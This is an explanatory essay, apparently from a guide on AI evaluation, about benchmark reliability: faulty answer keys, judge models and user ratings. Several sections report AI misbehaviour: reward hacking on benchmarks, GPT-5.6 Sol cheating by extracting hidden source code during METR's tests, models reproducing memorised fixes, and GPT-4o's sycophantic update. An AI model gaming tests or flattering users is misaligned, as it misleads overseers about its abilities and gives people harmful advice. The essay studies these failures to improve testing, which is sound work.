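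GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out about a month apart and both compared AI with paid professionals, but the GDPval result was about 19 times higher. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects, more visual work and a stricter standard, since a grader in GDPval could prefer a report that no client would have paid for. Neither percentage measures the share of office work that AI can do, and neither describes current systems, because much stronger models have come out in the year since.

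### Ranking, level and trend

A company that only wants to choose the best model needs the test ranking to hold in real work. METR's maintainer study offers a small check of this. It converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
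|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last by both measures, though GPT-5 ties for last when maintainers judge. By the tests, GPT-5 ranks second, almost level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests don't measure code quality, and METR found GPT-5's substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. The horizons are rough estimates, so the exact order in the last column means little. Still, the table is consistent with the ImageNet experiment, in which the order was least reliable among the top models. Test scores are a decent guide to which model is more useful when they differ widely, but not when they differ by only two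 or three patches.

The level of a test score doesn't carry over to useful work, and no standard discount will correct it. METR's adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A team that halved the published score would underestimate performance on some projects and overestimate it on others.

Forecasters could still use test scores to measure how fast models were improving if the gap between scores and usefulness stayed the same over time. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be chance. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the scores. Maintainers accepted more from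 newer models overall, so both measures show improvement, but nobody yet knows whether usefulness is growing as fast as the scores.

He and colleagues had the same difficulty at their company. They tried to measure how much output rose after each of three major model releases, then repeated the calculation for an invented release in August 2025, before any of the three had come out. The invented release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones, because AI use at the company was climbing so steeply that any date would have seemed to bring a large increase.

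A company that needs to know how often its programmers would accept a model's patches can measure this on its own code, much as the Michigan researchers checked the sepsis model on their own patients. Its programmers could review 50 patches by the model and 50 by colleagues without being told who wrote each one. Each acceptance rate will be accurate to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a difference of 30. The company can also return the rejected patches to the model with the reviewers' comments and record how many rounds of revision it needs and how much of the reviewers' time they take.

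## How often answer keys are wrong or can be gamed

A model can lose a mark without making a mistake. Experts re-marked models' answers to physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), which sorts lost marks by cause. In a model error, the question and the reference solution are sound and the model's answer is wrong. In a grader error, the model's answer is right but the marking program rejects it, usually because the model wrote a formula in a different but equivalent form. In a benchmark error, the question or the reference solution is defective.

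Some benchmark errors take no expertise to spot. In one problem from SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought, and the answer key gives 9 instead of 6. In another problem, a grasshopper jumped 2 inches farther than the grasshopper, and the question is how far the frog jumped. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives both examples and reports errors in fifteen benchmarks.

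### What the audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI picked the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the bug report. In 26, the tests checked for features missing from the problem description. All 82 had passed an earlier review in 2024, when OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500 for the benchmark.

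The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because models are especially likely to keep failing problems with unfair tests. *UGMathBench* (2025), which introduces a university-level mathematics benchmark, examined 300 versions of problems that a model had got wrong at least once and found 19 faulty (6.3 per cent), but estimated a rate of 2.7 per cent for the whole benchmark. If the 362 problems that OpenAI didn't audit were all sound, 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty. Some of the 362 probably have tests that accept incorrect repairs, which an audit of failures would miss.

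OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but withdrew the advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 as broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI's estimate of about 30 per cent leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed, because both reviews covered only flagged tasks.

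OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole set and judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's engineers reported a much higher figure, largely because they also counted tasks with tests that were too weak. Without those tasks, their figure would be about 25 per cent.

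Epoch AI checked its own benchmark, FrontierMath, which originally had 350 very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. People then reviewed the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 were corrected and 12 removed, or 42 per cent of the original set. This figure covers every problem, so selection doesn't inflate it, and Epoch AI had little reason to exaggerate faults in its own work. But outsiders can't easily repeat the check, because only twelve of the problems are public and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the rest.

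In the broadest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7 per cent of them. The rate was 13 per cent in mathematics and 14 per cent in coding, but about 42 per cent in both medicine and safety. Many of these faults were problems other than wrong answers. In mathematics, most were in the question, which might leave out information needed to determine the answer.

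The researchers checked 56 of the major findings by hand and found that 73 per cent were fully right and 91 per cent at least partly right, so the true rate may be closer to 20 per cent. But the agent also misses faults: it found only 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had already identified. The hand-checked findings came from 12 leading benchmarks, and the agent may be less accurate on medical questions than on those benchmarks.

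Even so, a health service that tests AI systems with a published medical benchmark should probably have the benchmark audited first. It could start with an AI audit, then have doctors check the questions that the software flags. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar AI audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than 15 dollars.

### Why METR found so few rejected patches

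OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems and thought the tests could reject correct fixes in 75 of them (54 per cent). But in METR's check of patches that had failed the same benchmark's tests, maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 problems.

The two groups answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a problem's tests could reject at least one correct repair, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. METR's sample was also small, with 31 patches, not chosen at random, that were left over from a pilot and a secondary check. Even a random sample with 1 valid case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent.

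The share of failures that are undeserved also depends on how good the model is. Suppose that 16 problems in 100 have tests that reject every correct repair, roughly the share that OpenAI's audit implies. A model that can solve half of all problems will fail 58: the 16 unfair ones and 42 of the other 84. Its repairs for 8 of the unfair ones were correct, so 14 per cent of its failures are undeserved. A model that can solve 95 per cent will fail only about 20 problems, and about 15 of those failures are undeserved. The same faulty tests therefore lower a better model's score much more, and an audit of a strong model's failures will find many faulty tests.

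METR's maintainers also rejected at least half of the patches that passed the tests. If they were equally strict with correct patches that had failed the tests, they would have accepted about 5 to 7 per cent of a mediocre model's failed patches, or one or two in 27. This rough calculation suggests that METR's result and OpenAI's are compatible.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose each question has two possible answers, such as "emergency" and "not an emergency". Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *k* the share of questions on which the key is right, and assume that the model and the key make their mistakes independently. The model gets a mark when both are right, which has probability *a* · *k*. It also gets a mark when both are wrong, because with only two answers they must have picked the same wrong one. The probability of that is (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*), so

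measured accuracy = *a* · *k* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*).

If the key is right on 90 per cent of questions, a model with a true accuracy of 97 per cent scores 87.6 per cent, with 87.3 points from right answers that match the key and 0.3 from wrong answers that match errors in the key. A model with a true accuracy of 93 per cent scores 84.4 per cent. A perfect model would score 90 per cent, since it would lose a mark wherever the key is wrong. Anyone who takes 100 per cent as the maximum will think the 97 per cent model gets about one answer in eight wrong, when it gets about one in 33 wrong.

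The gap between the two models has also shrunk, from 4 points to 3.2. The formula can be rewritten as (2*k* − 1)*a* + (1 − *k*), so each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2*k* − 1 points to the score, in this case 0.8. The noise in the comparison hardly changes, because a wrong key reverses which model gets the mark when the two disagree but doesn't make them disagree more often. If the models' own mistakes are independent and both answer the same questions, a tester needs about 730 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, compared with 460 with a perfect key.

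When the answer is a number or a formula, a model's wrong answer will rarely match a wrong answer in the key by chance, so the score is close to *a* · *k*, and errors in the key can only lower it. FrontierMath fits this pattern. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar.

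A benchmark with some wrong answers in its key can still rank models correctly. If the errors are independent and each question has two possible answers, the better model still gets the higher expected score as long as the key is right more than half the time. But real faults don't always affect every model equally. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found that removing the tasks they considered faulty changed some rankings and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9 per cent. Part of that rise is unavoidable, since removing tasks that models fail raises any average.

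### When a model has learned the key's mistakes

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and the key is wrong on 100 of them. A model with a true accuracy of 97 per cent gets about 876 marks: 873 from the 900 sound questions and 3 from the other 100, where only wrong answers earn marks. A second model, which was trained on the answer key, gets 93 per cent of the sound questions right, for 837 marks, and repeats the key's mistake on 80 of the others, for a total of 917. It scores 91.7 per cent to the first model's 87.6, although it gave the true answer to only about 86 per cent of the questions.

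The rival's score is also above 90 per cent, which even a perfect model wouldn't be expected to reach. A score above the ceiling set by the key's errors is therefore a warning sign, and SWE-bench Pro seems to have produced one. The best score on its public tasks had reached 80.3 per cent when OpenAI published its audit. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can supply at most 70 points, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks. Some of those points can be explained by weak tests that let incomplete repairs through. Even allowing for these, about 4 or 5 points on either of OpenAI's two counts must have come from tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading.

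A model can pass such a task by guessing well or because it already has access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI found more direct evidence on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the problem description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem's wording. A programmer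 who knows a project well would have some of the same advantages, but neither the programmer nor the model would have them on a company's private code.

### When qualified experts disagree

Experts don't always agree that a question has a right answer, though every question discussed so far has had one. They may also disagree about whether a key is faulty. The engineers who reviewed 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks counted 49 more broken ones than an AI-assisted review of the same tasks did.

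Suppose ten doctors judge the health service's 300 cases, agreeing on 200 and splitting six to four on the other 100. If the majority's verdict is the answer key, a doctor picked at random from the panel will match it on average in 200 + 60 = 260 cases, or 87 per cent. An assistant that scores 87 per cent has done as well as a typical member of the panel, so it would be unfair to treat the missing 13 points as mistakes. METR made a similar allowance when it adjusted for how often maintainers rejected human patches.

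The service could drop the 100 disputed cases. This would make the key more reliable but remove the difficult cases, where a patient may most need good advice. The service could instead give 0.6 of a mark for the majority's answer, 0.4 for the minority's and nothing for an answer that no doctor chose. The exam would then separate defensible from indefensible advice. But an answer's mark would depend on how many doctors chose it rather than on whether it is correct, and the four doctors in the minority might know the most about headaches.

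At a two-day session at Harvard, mathematicians grading AI-written proofs counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, which is roughly what journals mean by "accept with minor revisions". According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, some answers were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain. A chart from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences shows each reviewer's grade for each problem and AI system, with a separate symbol for answers that needed minor revisions. Readers can use it to see whether a system's score depends on one lenient reviewer.

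None of these methods can show which experts are right, though in medicine a follow-up sometimes can.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent can sometimes get full marks without attempting the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool called BenchJack that directs an AI coding agent to look for ways to do this. They ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the tool got a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The general problem is that the agent can often reach the answers or alter the results that the marking program relies on.

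This shows that cheating is possible but not how often models do it. BenchJack's agent studied each benchmark's code to look for ways to cheat, whereas a model under test normally just gets the task. The researchers also tried to repair the benchmarks. On four with better basic designs, up to three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly all to under 10 per cent, and on two of the four BenchJack could no longer find a way to cheat. On others, including SWE-bench Verified, the repairs blocked the original method but BenchJack soon found another. Some of these benchmarks let the agent work in the same environment as the marking program, and fixing that requires a redesign.

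Models do cheat when nobody has asked them to, and in June 2026 this prevented METR from measuring one of them. METR (2026) was trying to find the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its own set of software tasks. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

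| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. If the tester counts the four as failures, the success rate is 30 per cent, which assumes that the model could not have done the work honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70 per cent and assumes that it could have. Leaving them out gives 50 per cent and assumes that the model would have succeeded about as often as it did in its honest attempts. For Sol, excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the interval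 is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models in software and research. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol's figure would be more than twenty times as high, but a fair comparison would require rescoring the other models too.

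A company that wants working software has good reason to count cheating as failure, because code that only games the test is no use to it. But the 11.3-hour figure may be too low for judging how dangerous Sol could be, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could also change the instructions and run the tasks again.

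OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication because METR had seen confidential information. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but it warns the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

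## Using another model as the reference

When an answer key would take experts too long to write, or a question has no single right answer, testers often use a second model as the standard. The health service could do this in four ways. It could have a model mark the assistant's replies against a doctors' rubric. It could put the same questions to two assistants and have a pharmacist read only the replies that differ. It could test statistically whether the assistant it pays for still behaves like the one it evaluated. For a task with exact rules, such as finding a route through a city, it could compare the assistant with a complete model of those rules.

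### A model that marks against a rubric

OpenAI released the best-known example, HealthBench, in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, and 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and a grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L* that a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the highest possible total. The reply about chest pain that earned 2 points out of 8 on the health service's rubric would score 0.25.

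Physicians set this standard, so the grader has to apply each criterion as a physician would. OpenAI checked this using 60,896 physician judgements. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 score of 0.709, which measures how well it identifies both met and unmet criteria, with 1 being perfect. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes.

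Matching the average physician is less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians disagreed with one another in 22.5 per cent of cases. They marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, and two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree about 35 per cent of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The check also covered only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations, and left out the thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

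Better-written cases might help a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing or ambiguous information in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Clearer criteria may not be enough either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

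A rubric written for one country can also be wrong in another. When Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, they had to replace foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines. The 18 models ranked in a similar order on the adapted version and a plain translation, but the verdict changed on 17.7 per cent of the modified criteria. Noise from repeated grading changed the verdict on only 7.3 per cent.

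OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries. Its score adjusts for the length of replies, because length can influence automated graders (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beat doctors on this benchmark, even when the doctors had unlimited time and internet access. The benchmark's standard grader is also GPT-5.4, so the model apparently graded its own answers as well as the doctors'. The physicians' criteria limit how much it could favour its own answers, but some criteria leave room for judgement.

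### Errors that no criterion mentions

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics detect a mistake when it is the only thing wrong with a reply. They took replies written by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one clinical error into each, and scored both versions with the same rubric and grader.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
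|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31% | 58% | 11% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7% | 89% | 4% |

On HealthBench, a wrong dose lowered the score in only 20 per cent of pairs, although every clinician who reviewed a sample of these errors thought they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Advice to wait when the patient needed care lowered the score in 73 per cent. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that a reply might wrongly tell someone to wait, but can't list every wrong number it might contain. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per case, compared with eleven in HealthBench, so it has fewer chances to catch an error.

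When Farrow and colleagues tried two other models as graders on a similar set of HealthBench replies, the most common result was still the same score for both versions. Some of these ties are harmless, since about a fifth of the clinicians' reviews concluded that the error wouldn't affect care. Nobody had checked the original replies, and a reply that already failed a criterion couldn't lose more points on it. Even so, a high HealthBench score gives a parent little assurance that a recommended dose of paracetamol is safe.

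### When a weaker judge is good enough

A judge doesn't always need to be as capable as the system it checks. Drawing up a rota for 40 nurses is hard, but a simple program can check that nobody works the morning after a night shift. Similarly, a proof checker can verify proofs that it couldn't find itself.

A rubric can also make checking easier by supplying facts the judge lacks. Farrow and colleagues gave graders 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, one correct and one false but plausible, and measured how often they scored the correct one higher, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With a general rubric for accuracy, a small model, Qwen3-14B, reached 58 per cent and GPT-4.1 reached 79. With a detailed rubric that stated the relevant facts, they reached 79 and 83 per cent, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 4. This was an unusually favourable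 test, though, because the model that wrote the detailed rubrics had access to most of the research abstract that the correct answer came from.

Another way to supply facts is to let the judge search for them. Farrow and colleagues used 380 pairs of replies, each containing an original and a version with an inserted error, where both had received the same score. They had a model look up each claim. It flagged the inserted error in about 78 per cent of the pairs, but it also flagged something in 55 per cent of the original replies, and nobody could tell without an expert which of those flags were right.

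Neither method helps much when the judgement itself is difficult. To decide whether "rest at home" is safe advice for a particular headache, a judge has to solve much the same problem as the assistant did.

### Running two systems on the same questions

In differential testing, testers give two systems the same inputs, use a program to compare the outputs, and inspect the disagreements. This saves a lot of expert time. If a question has only one right answer, a disagreement shows that at least one system is wrong, but somebody still has to find out which.

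Suppose assistants A and B each answer the same 10,000 questions about doses and each get 500 wrong. They give the same wrong dose on 300 questions, and whenever else one is wrong, the other is right. They therefore disagree on 400 questions, 200 where A is wrong and 200 where B is wrong. A pharmacist who checks only those 400 finds 200 of A's errors by reviewing 4 per cent of the questions. A's other 300 errors are among the 9,600 questions on which the assistants agree, so the comparison doesn't flag them.

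If the service skips the pharmacist and counts A as right whenever it agrees with B, A scores 96 per cent. This is close to its true accuracy of 95 per cent only because the 300 false passes and 200 false fails almost cancel out. If new versions of A and B still make 500 errors each but share 450 of them, A's score rises to 99 per cent, although neither assistant has become more accurate.

### How often models make the same mistake

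Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

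Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer therefore can't assume that a judge from another company will make independent errors.

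Some of this agreement probably has an innocent explanation. One wrong option may be more plausible than the others. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models that both give the correct answer appear to share an error. This would inflate the figure most for accurate models, which make few real errors.

When a judge uses its own answers as the key, a system gets credit for sharing the judge's errors and none for correctly answering questions the judge got wrong. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weak system gets 60 of those 80 right and none of the other 20, but gives the judge's wrong answer on 12 of the 20. It scores 72, although its true score is 60. A strong system gets all of the judge's 80 right and 15 of the other 20, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 3 of the last 5. It scores 83, although its true score is 95. The weak system's score is too high,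 the strong one's is too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 11. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models, and some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

The ranking stays the same in this example, but it doesn't always. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had models mark open-ended answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked with a key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

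All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for the models' accuracy. They acknowledge that they haven't shown what causes this correlation. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, though faulty keys could have inflated that result too. Both studies used models that are now old, so the percentages may have changed. A tester can measure the problem directly by having experts mark a few hundred of the answers the judge has marked, then comparing the two sets of marks separately for each system.

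### Is it still the same model?

A company that hosts a model might replace it, or compress it to save money, without telling its customers. A customer can't discover this by repeating one question, because the same model may answer differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two distributions of replies: *P*, from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts, and *Q*, from the service. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from both and tests whether *P* = *Q*.

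One such test measures how alike two replies are, for instance by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If one model produced all the replies, a reply from the service should resemble the trusted copy's replies as much as those resemble one another. The auditor calculates

*D* = (similarity within *P*) + (similarity within *Q*) − 2 × (similarity between *P* and *Q*),

using averages over many pairs. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, *D* is 0.18. To find out whether chance could produce a value that large, the auditor can mix up the replies, divide them into two groups at random and recalculate *D* many times.

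*DiFR* (2025) describes another method, the rank-based uniformity test. For each prompt, the auditor takes one reply from the service and about 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the service's reply among them. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. Ranks that bunch together are a sign of a different model. This test needs the local copy's probabilities, whereas comparing similarity needs only the text of the replies.

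The health service can use these tests to check whether its old exam results still apply, which is useful given how much GLM-4.6's scores varied between providers. The tests don't measure how good the assistant is, because a faithful copy has all the original's errors, and a difference may mean that the developer has fixed something. They also miss changes that don't affect the replies to the chosen prompts. For a closed model, the service has no trusted copy to run, but it can save the replies from the day of the exam and compare later ones with them.

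### Comparing a network with the street map

For some tasks, a tester can write down every possible situation and every permitted move. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions and tested whether the networks had learned the map.

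A common test checks whether the next turn is legal, and the trained networks passed it almost 100 per cent of the time. One network, trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain why legal moves are weak evidence that a player knows the position. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A player who picks columns at random without looking at the board will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full. A tester has to look at longer sequences of moves to find out whether the player knows the position.

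They therefore designed two tests. In the compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so the network should accept the same onward directions after both. In the distinction test, the situations differ, and the network should identify directions that are possible in one but not the other. They also forced the networks to take random detours that always left a valid way to the destination.

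| Network trained on | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks through the streets | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The fall to 69 per cent is worse than it looks. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, about two thirds of routes would have no detour. The network trained on shortest routes therefore seems to have failed nearly every time it had to leave its planned route.

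Vafa and colleagues also drew the maps that the networks' directions implied. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain these flaws.

Yet the random-walk network coped well with detours, so a wrong implied map doesn't always lead to failure. A simpler explanation for the other network's failures may be that it was trained only on drivers taking the shortest route. The exact map was still valuable because it exposed a weakness that the legal-turn test had missed. Nobody has such a map for chest pain, but a health service could write exact rules for small parts of its work, such as calculating a dose from a child's weight.

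### Checking answers against each other

Metamorphic testing checks whether an expected relation holds between answers to related questions, so it needs no reference answer. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 still knows that sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*. If a program's results for 1.234 and π − 1.234 differ by more than rounding error, at least one result is wrong.

For the paracetamol question, a tester might expect the dose to double when a small child's weight doubles. If the assistant recommends 180 milligrams for 12 kilograms and 400 for 24, at least one answer breaks the usual rule, though the test can't show which. The dose should also stay the same when the tester gives the weight in pounds or changes the child's name. Without needing a doctor to supply the right answer, this kind of test would have exposed the asthma problem described earlier, in which three models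 changed their advice when they had to answer with a single letter.

But suppose the assistant always calculates 30 milligrams per kilogram, twice the usual maximum. It recommends 360 milligrams for the first child and 720 for the second, so the dose doubles as expected. It also gives the same overdose however the tester words the question. The assistant passes all these checks, but a pharmacist's answer key would reveal the error at the first question.

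The relation can also be wrong. By weight alone, a 40-kilogram person would get 600 milligrams and an 80-kilogram person would get 1,200, but the usual maximum for a single adult dose is 1,000. A tester who applied the doubling rule here would reject a correct answer.

The two methods work well together. If a pharmacist confirms the dose for 12 kilograms, the tester can use the doubling rule to check the doses for 6 and 24 kilograms, and the rule about pounds to check all three again. One expert answer then covers six questions, and the assistant that doubles every dose fails all of them.

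## Whether users can tell when a system is failing them

Some questions, such as "Was I wrong to leave my sister's wedding early?", have no reference answer that an expert could supply. Companies that run chatbots often let users judge the replies to such questions. Users press a thumbs-up button, give a star rating or pick the better of two replies, and the company can compare these signals in an A/B test. This needs no answer key, but it assumes that people recognise bad behaviour when they see it. OpenAI released a faulty update in April 2025 partly because it relied on that assumption.

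### An update that its users liked

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update of 24 and 25 April made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of reply that score well on several reward signals more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, so the thumbs ratings may be only part of the cause.

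Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company released the new version because of the good offline and A/B results, despite the testers' concerns.

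OpenAI changed its mind after two days of monitoring. On Sunday night, it altered the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both in training the model and among the test's measures. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, and the next A/B test shows an improvement. The offline tests didn't have this weakness, but they couldn't reveal a fault that nobody had written questions about. In the terms used earlier, recognition was low in the A/B test, and the offline tests gave the error too little exposure.

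OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That remedy assumes that satisfied users are better off, which researchers have since tested.

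### Bad advice with good ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those whose model endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than the others did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

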